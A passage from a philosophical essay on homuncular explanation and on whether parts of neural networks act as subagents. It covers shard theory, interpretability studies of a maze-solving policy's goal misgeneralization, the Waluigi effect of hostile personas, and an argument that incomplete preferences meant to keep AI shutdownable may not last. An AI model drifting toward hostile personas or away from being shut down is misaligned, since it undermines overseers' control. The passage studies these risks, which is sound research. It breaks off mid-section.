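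Some words do apply to parts of the body, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. Bennett and Hacker think "believes" does not, because the evidence that someone believes something is how she behaves. A child who sees the cat run under the sofa and goes to look for it shows that she thinks it is there. No part of her brain can search under the sofa or look puzzled when the cat is missing.

This objection and the regress can each arise without the other. Suppose a scientist says that the visual cortex "sees" edges, and explains what she means entirely in terms of cells and their connections. Her explanation avoids the regress, but Bennett and Hacker would still object to the word "sees". In *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, Sober (1982) imagines surgeons opening a man's skull and finding intelligent little men at work. If these were complete people, they could see in the ordinary sense,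 so it would be correct to say that they see. But anyone who explained all seeing by such little men would still face the regress.

### The little man's library

In "The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation" (1968), Fodor deliberately put a little man in the head who ties our shoes by following written instructions. Fodor says the explanation lies in the instructions, although the theory looks like exactly the sort to avoid. In a passage that Pasanek (2011) reproduces in an archive of metaphors for the mind, he calls the little man "a representative pro tem" for whatever really applies the instructions, and adds that he knows of no correct theory that specifies what that is.

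Fodor also uses the story to avoid one form of Ryle's regress. In another passage in the archive, Pasanek quotes him as saying that the little man's library has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking Latin fluently. If speaking Latin well needed separate instructions, then following those instructions well would need more, and so on. Fodor answers that "well" describes how the man performs and doesn't name a further task, which Ryle could also have said of his clown.

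The little man still has to read the pamphlets, which takes intelligence. To get rid of him, a theorist has to break his work into tasks that require less and less intelligence. In William Lycan's version of this strategy, quoted in Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, a team of homunculi replaces the single one, and each member is "more specialized and less talented" than the whole person.

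Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version in *Brainstorms* (1978), using computer programming as his model. *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) quotes the central passage. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English starts with a flow chart of "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like". The programmer breaks each of these into less clever ones, until none has to do anything harder than pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can do that, so the little men are no longer needed, which Dennett calls "discharging" them. The series is finite because each inner agent needs less intelligence than the one it helps to explain.

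### Recognising a face, in three levels

Suppose a woman sees her brother across a station and waves. If we explain this by saying an inner recogniser recognised him, we start the regress. We might instead divide the work between a describer, which turns the image of a face into three numbers, and a matcher, which compares the numbers with stored lists and outputs a name.

Say the stored numbers are (4, 7, 2) for her brother and (6, 3, 5) for a neighbour, and the face in the station gives (5, 6, 2). The matcher has parts that subtract, square and add:

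brother: (5 − 4)² + (6 − 7)² + (2 − 2)² = 2

neighbour: (5 − 6)² + (6 − 3)² + (2 − 5)² = 19

Another part picks the smaller total, and a final part checks that this total is no more than 4. Without that check, the woman would greet every stranger as the person he most resembles.

| Level | Description in agent words | What it leaves to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | She recognises her brother | How she tells his face from others |
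| The matcher | It finds out whose face this is | How it compares the numbers |
| The part that picks a total | It decides that 2 is less than 19 | Only how to build a circuit whose output depends on which number is smaller |

The agent words are still useful for the matcher. We can predict from "it finds the most similar face" that it will have trouble with two brothers who look alike, without doing any calculations. The words stop being useful at the lowest level, where saying that a part "decides" which number is smaller doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from a description of the circuit.

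The division also lets us predict a particular mistake, which we couldn't do from the claim that an inner recogniser recognises faces. A stranger whose face gives (4, 6, 3) would score 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 against her brother's numbers, so the woman would wave at him just as readily.

If all we can say of the describer is that it picks out what is distinctive about a face, we have assumed most of the ability we set out to explain, so the describer needs to be broken down as well. The blog Conscious Entities describes such a breakdown in its account of Dennett's strategy, from a homunculus that sees the whole picture, through others that recognise lines and colours, to one that reports only whether a spot is white. Breaking down the describer is the difficult part in practice, because the three numbers have to stay roughly the same when the light changes or the brother turns his head. The example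 also covers only the choice of a name, not what it is like for the woman to see him or why she is pleased.

Bennett and Hacker don't accept that weakening the agent words makes them harmless. Dennett had suggested that part of a brain can "sort of" believe something, as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker answer that the child shows her partial belief by what she says and where she points, and part of a brain can't speak or point. In their view, saying that the hippocampus "sort of" remembers explains nothing.

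Bennett and Hacker make the same complaint about research on patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Some neuroscientists explain these patients' odd behaviour by saying that one hemisphere doesn't know what the other has seen. Bennett and Hacker reply that our only explanation is the cut connection and the location of different functions in each hemisphere, and that talk of what a hemisphere knows makes it sound as though we have more.

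They are right that "sort of" explains nothing by itself. But they also say that neuroscientists are free to introduce new concepts, and in the matcher's case the new concept has a clear meaning. "It finds out whose face this is" means that it outputs the name with the smallest total, provided the total is within the limit. Anyone who dislikes "finds out" can use the longer description without losing any meaning. The objection is stronger when a scientist says that part of a brain knows or decides something but can't say what would be different if it didn't.

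### Mindless agents and selfish neurons

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the word "agent" for parts that have no minds. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he describes a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on others called Begin, Add and End, and Add relies on Find, Get and Put. Together with everything it controls, Builder seems to know how to build towers, but by itself it only turns other agents on and off. Minsky's agents are therefore components, and perhaps modules, but calling them agents doesn't make them subagents.

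Minsky's agents can still conflict. He adds a Wrecker, which knocks towers down and needs the child's hands just as Builder does. If the conflict lasts long enough, the agent in charge of play loses control and the child may go off to eat or sleep. This conflict resembles the one Plato found in the thirsty man, but it doesn't require a person on each side. Minsky's sketch doesn't yet fully explain tower-building, because Find has to locate a suitable block among the toys, and getting a machine to do that is a large problem in itself.

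Dennett still thinks his own version is basically right, but he now says he stopped the regress "at least one step too early", and he regrets comparing the homunculi to a committee. The word suggests an orderly bureaucracy, which suits a computer, whose circuits get their power however well they do their jobs. He has come to believe that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and that the winners are those that gain more influence in the brain's networks.

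On this view a neuron, unlike an adding circuit, has needs of its own, though Dennett thinks it is no more conscious than a fungus cell. This doesn't bring back the infinite regress, since nobody explains a neuron's needs by positing something inside it that has needs. But smaller parts needn't be simpler in every way. A neuron may be more complicated than the matcher in the face example, but the regress still stops because the neuron can't recognise the woman's brother. The competition is a hypothesis, which Dennett presents as a change of mind, not as an experimental result.

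### Faculties as mechanisms

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor used the same approach to bring back the faculties. Hufendiek and Wild (2015), in *Faculties and Modularity*, describe how far these had fallen out of favour. Many nineteenth-century psychologists explained memory by associations between ideas, with no separate power to store or retrieve them. The behaviourists of the early twentieth century tried to do without inner powers altogether. The anatomist Franz Joseph Gall was an exception. Around 1800, he divided the mind into many specific faculties and assigned each one a place in the brain. Most of his list now looks absurd, but Fodor thought Gall was right about perception.

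Fodor defines the language faculty as "whatever is the normal cause of one's ability to speak". This definition alone seems to explain speech no better than a "digestive faculty" explains digestion. Fodor avoids Locke's complaint by also describing what such mechanisms are like, in ways that researchers can test. He lists nine typical features of a module. For example, it works fast and automatically, it deals with one kind of input, and damage to it has specific effects, as when someone loses the ability to recognise faces but little else.

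The most important feature is informational encapsulation, which means that a module can use only some of the information the person has. The usual evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People who know the lines are equal still see one as longer. The test for encapsulation is therefore to give someone relevant information and see whether the module's output changes.

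Encapsulation makes Fodor's definition of a module stricter than the one based on ablation. It also gives a more exact meaning to the idea that an inner agent should be less clever than the whole. An encapsulated visual system can't be a miniature copy of the person, because the person knows the lines are equal but the visual system doesn't use that knowledge.

Hufendiek and Wild point out that a system could be specialised or encapsulated without being both. A specialised system might respond only to faces but draw on everything the person knows, including who is likely to be at the station. An encapsulated system might ignore what the person knows but respond to every kind of stimulus. An illusion also doesn't show that a system is completely encapsulated. The Müller-Lyer lines show only that one belief fails to affect one visual judgment, and an experimenter would have to try many others.

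Fodor doesn't think the whole mind works this way. When the woman at the station decides whether the man is her brother, she may use her knowledge that her brother is supposed to be in Lisbon this week. Almost anything she knows might be relevant, so the system that forms beliefs can't be encapsulated, and Fodor concludes that it isn't modular. He also states a half-joking law that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

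Fodor replaces part of the little man with mechanisms, but leaves the part that weighs all the evidence undivided. Hufendiek and Wild compare this with Descartes, who separated the pure intellect from the faculties that depend on the body, though Fodor does not want to revive an immaterial soul.

Peter Carruthers and others reply that the whole mind is modular. They argue that complex biological systems evolve in small steps, which requires separable parts. But Hufendiek and Wild note that "module" here often means only a separable functional component, which need not be encapsulated. Fodor could agree that the higher mind has parts in that weaker sense. Neither side would then have explained how those parts weigh the evidence.

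### Is it a fallacy at all?

Figdor argues that we can explain a thing's ability by attributing the same ability to one of its parts, which nearly everyone so far has assumed is a mistake. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. Scientists routinely describe wholes and parts in the same terms, and nobody objects that this leads to a regress.

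Figdor then asks why minds should be an exception. The worry is that if a part of the mind decides, the mystery of deciding remains. She thinks rotation isn't mysterious, wherever it occurs, because we are familiar with it from spinning tops and dancers and have equations for determining whether something is rotating, whatever its size. She says we are also familiar with deciding, and that psychologists now have equations for it too.

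Her main example is the drift-diffusion model of choices between two options, such as whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. In a simple version, a running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the right answer at a rate v, with random noise of strength s. The person responds when the total reaches +a (the right answer) or −a (the wrong one). The chance of a right answer is

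1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²)),

and the average time to reach a decision is (a/v) tanh(va/s²). With v and s both equal to 1, raising a from 1 to 2 increases accuracy from 88% to 98%, but the average time goes up from 0.76 to 1.93. This matches the way people make fewer mistakes when an experimenter tells them to take their time.

Researchers have also used the model to study decisions in fruit flies. Figdor argues that experiments should decide whether it fits a fly or a group of neurons, so philosophers shouldn't rule out in advance that parts of people can do what people do. She rejects Bennett and Hacker's objection for that reason. She also criticises Dennett's answer to them, because if every ability of a part counts by definition as a lesser, "sort of" ability, no evidence could show that a part has the full ability.

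The best answer to Figdor uses Sober's distinction, which Figdor herself cites, between explaining a single event and explaining what an ability is. Finding an intelligent homunculus in a man's head might help explain why he doesn't walk into walls, but it wouldn't explain what seeing is. Similarly, an animal may digest a meal with the help of a parasite that can digest, but to explain what digestion is, we would also have to explain how the parasite digests.

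Sober's distinction supports Figdor's claim that it isn't always an error to explain an ability of the whole by giving the same ability to a part. It also shows why the old rule against doing so was sensible in psychology. The question there is usually how anything can see or decide at all, and a part that decides would need the same explanation.

Figdor replies that we can use the model to answer the general question, just as we use the equations of motion to say what rotation is. But the drift-diffusion model helps because it describes a decision in terms of adding up and reaching a limit, neither of which is a decision. It serves the same purpose as Dennett's adders and subtractors, without going down through several levels. So Figdor may well be right that we don't need a series of ever stupider agents, but her own example still explains deciding in terms of something simpler.

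Deciding also differs from rotating. Anything that fits the equations for rotation rotates, but a grain of pollen drifting in a current between two walls could fit the drift-diffusion equations, and we wouldn't say it decides which wall to hit. Figdor would point out that the psychological model concerns responses to stimuli, which the pollen doesn't make. She also accepts that a successful fit doesn't prove that "decide" means the same thing in both cases. A good fit between the model and a group of neurons would therefore support the claim that the neurons accumulate evidence to a limit, but showing that this amounts to deciding would take a further argument.

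### When an inner agent explains something

Inner agents can explain how an ability is possible only if they are simpler than the whole with respect to that ability. An agent as clever as the person can still be useful for other purposes. Figdor mentions Joseph Margolis's example of Freud, who described a complex unconscious. A hidden wish might explain why a man keeps forgetting a particular appointment, if there is evidence for it, but it can't explain what it is to have a wish.

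We also need to know what each part receives, what it does with it and where the result goes, because the same simple parts can produce quite different results. If the matcher picked the larger total instead of the smaller one, it would choose the neighbour, whose total is 19. The last part would reject that total as over the limit, and the woman would walk past her brother. We couldn't predict which result to expect from a list of her parts that included only a describer, some adders and a part that compares numbers.

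Finally, someone must be able to replace the agent words with a description of what the parts do, though not necessarily right away. Fodor's little man was acceptable in 1968 because Fodor said what the little man stood for and admitted that nobody could yet describe it. But suppose a psychologist says that an inner censor keeps shameful memories out of a man's mind, and can explain this only by saying that the censor knows which memories are shameful. She then has a second mind to explain. If she can say which signals block the recall of a memory and what triggers them, "censor" becomes an optional short name for that process.

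## When part of a network would count as an agent

Anyone who claims to have found a subagent in a network has to show that the component has a goal of its own and pursues it. Being able to describe what a part does without agent words doesn't tell us which parts, if any, those words accurately describe.

### A thermostat, a blink and a route planner

Three tests would help:

1. The part has a stable end. It pushes towards the same outcome in many different situations.
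2. It changes its means. If its usual route to the outcome fails, it finds another, even one that training never rewarded.
3. No fixed response describes it as well. A list of rules such as "in this situation, do that" predicts its behaviour less accurately, or has to be enormously long.

If a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, that rule predicts everything it does. When someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer, which looks like extra effort to keep the room at about 20 degrees. When the boiler breaks, the thermostat just goes on closing the same switch. The rule already covers both cases, so we learn nothing more by adding that the thermostat wants a warm room.

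The blink reflex is a weaker candidate for an agent. A puff of air makes the eyelid close, which protects the eye, but the eyelid also closes against an eye drop that would have helped. If someone holds the lid open, the reflex has no other way to protect the eye, though the person may do so by turning her head away.

A car's route planner can change how it reaches a destination. If a road closes, it finds another route, perhaps one it has never produced before. On a map with 1,000 junctions, a table of fixed responses would need an entry for each of 999,000 pairs of start and destination, and a new table for every closure. The description "it takes the shortest open route" covers all of these cases. But the planner has no stable goal, because the driver sets the destination and the planner works just as well towards the next one.

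Part of a network could plan without being a subagent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a recurrent network plans in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Such machinery could find a new path when a box blocks the old one, but it might plan toward whatever goal the rest of the network supplied.

### Shards and subagents

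Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to a reward. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, holds that in a person or an AI system this usually produces a collection of shards rather than a single goal, such as getting as much reward as possible. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts, typically ones like those in which rewards came before.

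*Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (LawrenceC, 2022), a summary of the theory, gives the example of a baby with a "juice shard", which influences the baby's planning by bringing memories of juice to mind. Reinforcement has strengthened this behaviour because it has led to juice in the past. The theory gives no reason to expect the shard to draw attention to a nearby juice pouch if it has never done so before, even if that would also work. LawrenceC writes that "by default, shards aren't doing their own planning or search". The juice shard therefore has something like a stable goal, but it can't change how it pursues that goal, and by default it isn't a subagent.

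LawrenceC contrasted shards with the parts in subagent models, which are supposed to be fairly rational agents. Kaj Sotala, who had written a series on subagents in the human mind, replied that the difference was smaller than it looked. In his model, parts can also be inactive most of the time. They send competing bids to a mechanism that picks a winner, partly based on past rewards. Some parts are goal-directed, but others are "habitual" and mostly carry out strategies that reinforcement has strengthened.

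Sotala gives the example of a person whose anger has often caused harm. Anything that blocks the anger, such as a feeling of confusion, then tends to be rewarded. Eventually the person seems to have a "confusion" subagent that wants to keep the anger away, though reward has only strengthened a rule for producing confusion.

LawrenceC found "habitual subagents" an odd phrase, since "agent" suggests a goal, and Sotala said he had drifted towards words like "subsystems" and "parts" for that reason. They seem to have disagreed mainly about wording, but calling something an agent leads to different predictions than calling it a habit. If a subagent is producing confusion to block anger, then preventing the confusion should bring on some other obstacle, such as sudden tiredness, whereas if the confusion is only a habit, the anger should come through.

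Someone can also accept that these conflicts exist but deny that separate parts produce them. On this view, a mind is one process with inconsistent preferences. When a person talks to her "lazy" and "ambitious" sides, she is grouping some of her preferences and naming the groups. The names may help her notice preferences she usually ignores, and even help predict her behaviour fairly well, but they don't describe how her mind works.

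If ambition is a part of the network, it should be possible to strengthen or weaken all the ambitious preferences together and leave the others alone. There is no particular reason to expect them to change together if ambition is only a label.

### What would compete inside a network?

A network has only weights and activations, so it isn't obvious what competing shards would be. They could be loosely connected circuits, each of which would raise the scores of certain actions in situations like those where the actions earned rewards. A softmax would then turn the scores into probabilities.

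Suppose one circuit gives "left" a score of 2 and another gives "up" a score of 2, so each action has a probability of 50%. If the second score rises to 3, the probability of "left" falls to 27%, even though the first circuit is doing exactly what it did before. These circuits compete only because probabilities have to add up to 1.

A network might instead interpret the situation first and then choose a single action, in which case any rival circuits would produce rival interpretations. Or its circuits might be so entangled that every reward changes all of them slightly. We can only find out which is true by looking inside a network that seems to have more than one goal.

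### The mouse and the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to guide a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

Turner, Mini and Grietzer (2023), in the post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, used shard theory to decide what to look for in the network. They started with the idea of a conflict between a "cheese shard" and a "top-right corner shard", but came to think this was too simple, partly because the mouse sometimes went to neither place.

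The follow-up paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), covers about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was fewer steps from the fork. The straight-line distance between the two also mattered, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps.

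If a network had learned only to get rewards quickly, its behavior should depend on the number of steps to the cheese and not on how close the cheese looks. The result therefore fits an influence that depends on context. It also fits a single process that combines both attractions in one calculation, so the researchers had to examine the network's internals to distinguish the two explanations.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and picked out by eye eleven channels whose positive values followed it. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the mouse's choice mainly,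 though not entirely, by carrying the location of the cheese.

The researchers also edited the channels by hand. They chose a position in channel 55 and set the activation there, one of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to 5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for targets far from the path to the top-right corner.

On 13 by 13 mazes with no cheese, the average probability of the right move was 0.647 per step along the path to the target. At that rate, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time, though it can recover from errors. Editing all eleven channels raised the average to 0.695. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

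Another edit used a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse there, though subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects, which suggests that the two influences are at least partly separate.

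### A motive or a map?

One reader of the post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motive to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. The team replied that "motivation" has to reduce to simple operations somewhere, and that the term was shorthand for a circuit that attracts the mouse to a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. They added that different cheese-tracking channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

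The reply is reasonable, but the reader's distinction can be tested. A map showing where the cheese is would be as useful to a mouse that avoids cheese as to one that likes it. To find a motive, researchers would have to change how strongly the mouse seeks the cheese, or make the mouse avoid it, while the network still locates the cheese correctly. Moving the marker on the map doesn't meet this condition, because it makes the network locate the cheese in the wrong place.

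The cheese vector results also look more like changes to the map. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in or near the same place, as if the researchers had covered up that spot. This would explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network could already detect the cheese.

The experiments don't show the channels finding another way to reach a goal when one is blocked, either. These mazes have no loops, so there is never a second route to the cheese. The network can find its way through many arrangements of walls, but it uses that skill to reach the cheese, the corner or a spot an experimenter has chosen. In terms of the route planner, the channels seem to be one of the places where the network stores a destination.

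*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examined a later layer of the same network. In that layer, channel 121 mostly means "go up" and channel 73 means "go right". When the cheese was in its usual corner, a high total in channel 121 almost always indicated that the path to the cheese went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, a high total often indicated the path to the corner instead, and the mouse still went up about 95% of the time.

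In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. This confirms that the channel affects the mouse's movements and isn't just correlated with them.

The same channel can therefore help the mouse reach the cheese in one maze and the corner in another. This is evidence against the mouse having two shards that stay separate all the way from perception to action, though they could still be separate earlier in the network. The influence of the cheese depends on context, as shard theory predicts. The studies provide good evidence of separable influences on the mouse's choices, but they don't show that either influence is a subagent.

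### Preference by committee

Another argument for subagents starts from a system's choices rather than its internals. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth imagines an agent that likes both pepperoni and mushrooms on its pizza. It won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. It isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap.

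Such an agent has incomplete preferences. We can't describe it in the usual way, with a utility function that gives each pizza a single number, where a higher number always wins and equal numbers mean indifference. But we can describe it as a committee of two members, each with a number for each pizza:

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
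| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

Each member vetoes any trade that lowers their number. The committee will trade a plain pizza for a pepperoni one, but it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. More complicated preferences may need more members. He extends the argument to preferences that depend on the past, such as those of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after visiting Washington, but Boston to New York after visiting Philadelphia. This only requires treating "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different options. He suggests that this gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain competing subagents.

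But showing that a committee could have made these choices doesn't show that one did. The rule "accept a trade only if you keep every topping you have" leads to the same choices without any members. A committee with different members could also make the same choices. If we changed the pepperoni lover's numbers to 0, 2, 1 and 3, and the mushroom lover's to 0, 1, 2 and 3, both members would like both toppings, but the committee would still accept and refuse the same trades.

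### Trading vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), he credits Nate Soares with persuading him that the members would do better by giving up some of their vetoes.

The example has two people, John and David, who share a pizza. These are three of the toppings and how much each person values them:

| Topping | John | David |
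|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni. They could agree that John will sometimes allow the first trade and David will sometimes allow the second. If they choose the probabilities carefully, they will end up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often.

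Suppose John and David would otherwise get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%, and the agreement changes this to 20%, 30% and 50%. John's average value rises from 2.1 to 2.2, and David's from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members will keep making such agreements until the committee acts as if it had a single utility function.

This matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. If systems tend to fill in their missing preferences, that safeguard may not last.

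Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch, not a general proof, and list several problems with it. In their example, John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make their agreement. They may also expect different offers, in which case no agreement might suit them both. The value of a pizza can also depend on what they could later exchange it for.

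Applying this idea to a network raises a further difficulty, because an agreement needs at least two parties. If the choices come from a rule about keeping toppings, there are no parties to bargain. If real subagents could exchange vetoes, they should start to accept some trades they used to refuse, while a fixed rule would keep refusing them. This would be a useful test, but passing it wouldn't prove that there were several agents. A single agent with incomplete preferences might accept the same trades if it compared whole plans in advance and chose one it didn't like less than another.

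### Agents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) describe more mathematically how agents could combine in a network. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, based on the idea that an agent favours the outcomes it predicts. For a language model, the outcomes could be the possible next tokens.

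Their main way of combining agents is the logarithmic pool. For two agents it is

P(o) = P_1(o)^β₁ × P_2(o)^β₂ / Z,

where β₁ and β₂ are weights that sum to 1, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Because the probabilities are multiplied, an outcome that one agent considers very unlikely gets a low probability in the pool, even if the other agent likes it.

An agent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the outcome. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because training a language model maximises the log probability of its training text. An agent gains from joining the pool if its welfare is higher when the outcomes follow the pool's probabilities than when they follow its own:

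Δ_i = Σ P(o) log P_i(o) − Σ P_i(o) log P_i(o).

Suppose two agents with equal weight assign probabilities to two outcomes, A and B. The first gives A a probability of 0.9, and the second gives it 0.6. The pool's probability for A is √(0.9 × 0.6) / (√(0.9 × 0.6) + √(0.1 × 0.4)) = 0.786. The second agent gains 0.075 because the outcome it slightly prefers has become more likely. The first agent loses 0.25 because it gives B a very low score, and B's probability is now 0.21 instead of 0.1.

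Lee and colleagues prove that with two outcomes and two different agents, one agent can never gain unless the other loses. We can see why by simplifying the formula. If an agent gives A a probability of x and the pool gives it p, then

Δ = (p − x) log(x / (1 − x)).

An agent that prefers A gains only if p is higher than its own probability x, and one that prefers B gains only if p is lower. But p always lies between the two agents' probabilities, so if both prefer A, the one that prefers it more strongly loses, and if they prefer different outcomes, both lose.

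With three outcomes, both can gain. Here is an example with equal weights:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Second agent | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each agent nearly rules out the other's second choice, so the pool makes B and C unlikely and their shared favourite more likely. Each agent gains about 0.03.

A simple average of their probabilities would be 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and each would lose about 0.27. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make one agent better off without making another worse off. This is because the averaged probabilities are at least as uncertain as the agents' own probabilities are on average, and this measure of welfare penalises uncertainty.

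Adding outcomes doesn't guarantee agreement, though, because some sets of agents can't all gain from pooling, whatever their weights. If we divide an agent into subagents, one of them may lose from joining a pool even though the agent as a whole gains.

### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. In this claimed effect, training a language model to have a desirable character can make the opposite character easier to bring out. They treat each character, or persona, as one of the distributions in a pool.

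Suppose a model gives either a helpful or a hostile reply. A persona called Luigi favours helpful replies by 9 to 1, one called Waluigi favours hostile replies by 9 to 1, and a neutral persona favours neither.

| | Luigi's weight | Waluigi's weight | Neutral weight | Chance of a helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 61% |
| Luigi gains from neutral | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 66% |
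| Luigi and Waluigi both gain | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 61% |

If Luigi's weight has to rise while the model's behaviour stays the same, something must cancel the effect. In the last row, Waluigi cancels it. Lee and colleagues prove a general version for small changes, which gives a minimum for how much opposed personas must gain when the behaviour can change by only a limited amount.

Like opposed personas, helpful ones can cancel the effect. If there were a second helpful persona just like Luigi, its weight could fall by 0.1 while Luigi's rose by 0.1, and Waluigi's weight wouldn't have to change. The general theorem allows for this by subtracting a term for any helpful persona that loses weight.

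Lee and colleagues then say that Waluigi must gain weight when it is the only opposed persona and no other persona loses weight. This case can't arise. The weights sum to 1, so if Luigi gains and no other persona loses, Waluigi has to lose, and the behaviour would then change by more than the theorem allows. Waluigi does have to gain if the extra weight comes from neutral personas, as in the last row of the table.

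The result also depends heavily on the requirement that the model's behaviour stay nearly the same. Developers who train a model to be more helpful usually want its behaviour to change. The theorem requires Waluigi's weight to rise only if the permitted change in behaviour is smaller than the change Luigi's extra weight would cause.

Another theorem compares two ways to make a bad outcome less likely: strengthening Luigi alone, and deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing him. For the same small change to the model's output distribution, the second can reduce the probability of that outcome more. Developers could use this only if they could identify the opposed persona in a real model and suppress it without strengthening something else. Lee and colleagues say that the personas are "heuristic names for directions or components" in their theory, and that the theory doesn't require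 them to match any identifiable circuit.

### Finding subagents or representing them

Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be divided into any number of different agents, two or more. In the first example, the pool gave A a probability of 0.786. The agents' odds in favour of A were 9 and 1.5, which multiply to 13.5. Any two equally weighted agents whose odds multiply to 13.5 would produce the same pool. For example, their odds could be 27 and 0.5, which are probabilities of about 0.96 and 0.33.

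Both agents prefer A in the original pair, but they prefer different outcomes in the new pair. The output probabilities are identical, so we can't tell from them whether the network contains two agents that agree or two that are in conflict.

By another of the theorems, an analyst can choose any set of agents in advance and still find others that combine with them to give the required distribution. We could therefore describe any language model's output as the work of a group that includes a murderer or a saint.

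Requiring every agent to gain would rule out many of these divisions but still leave more than one. In the example with three outcomes, we could change the first agent very slightly and adjust the second to keep the pool the same, and both would still gain.

The theory can be applied to real components. If we ignore a rescaling step, a transformer's scores for the next token are a sum of contributions from its attention heads and MLP blocks. The softmax turns any such sum into a logarithmic pool, so each head's contribution defines an "agent", but so does the combined contribution of the odd-numbered neurons. The definition refers only to a distribution at one moment, so a part can satisfy it without having a stable goal or changing how it pursues one.

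To find a subagent this way, researchers would have to choose a component before deciding what goal to attribute to it. They could identify which outcomes it makes more likely on one set of prompts, and check whether it promotes the same outcomes on very different prompts. They could then block the usual way of reaching those outcomes and see whether the component starts to promote another way. If it just continues to raise the probability of the same words, it is more like a thermostat that keeps signalling a broken boiler.

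## Several voices in one model's reasoning

Reasoning models often write as if several people were arguing. One voice proposes an approach, another objects, and a third looks for a compromise. This case invites talk of inner agents more than any other, because the voices appear in the text the model writes.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (January 2026), by Junsol Kim and colleagues, is the main study of this pattern. They use "society of thought" to mean "text generation that simulates social exchange among multiple perspectives". This definition refers only to text, whereas Minsky's society of mind, which they cite as a forerunner, was made of mechanisms.

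Someone who says that a model reasons as a society could be making any of three claims:

1. The text has the form of a dialogue.
2. That form helps the model reach right answers.
3. Distinct agents inside the model produce the text.

A model's reasoning could take the form of a dialogue without being more accurate as a result. Even if the dialogue form did make it more accurate, the model might not contain separate agents.

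### Counting questions and objections

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, maths, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. They compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, because each pair shares a base model.

The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted how often four "conversational behaviours" appeared in each reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer. In the table, agreement is the correlation between the judge's counts and a human rater's, where 1 is perfect. The last two columns give the percentage-point difference in the share of traces that contained the behaviour more than once.

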